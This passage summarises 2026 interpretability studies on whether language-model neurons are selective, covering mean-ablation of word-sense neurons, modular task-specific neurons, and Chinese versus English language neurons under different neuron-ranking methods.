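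Recent evidence from language models gives more support to the idea that neurons are selective. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) took neurons that distinguish two meanings of a word and replaced their activations with their averages. In models of up to 345 million parameters, this changed the output three to five times as much as the same intervention on matched groups. In models of 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed the output only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much, and all the effects were small. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found that deactivating neurons important for one linguistic task disrupted other linguistic tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%.

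*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compared Chinese and English in 17 models, selecting neurons by gradient times activation. Deactivating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in every model, but the results for English were less consistent. Ranking neurons by the size of their activations instead changed which language showed language-specific structure and how clearly. The only conclusion that held under both rankings was that most models have some such structure in identifiable places.
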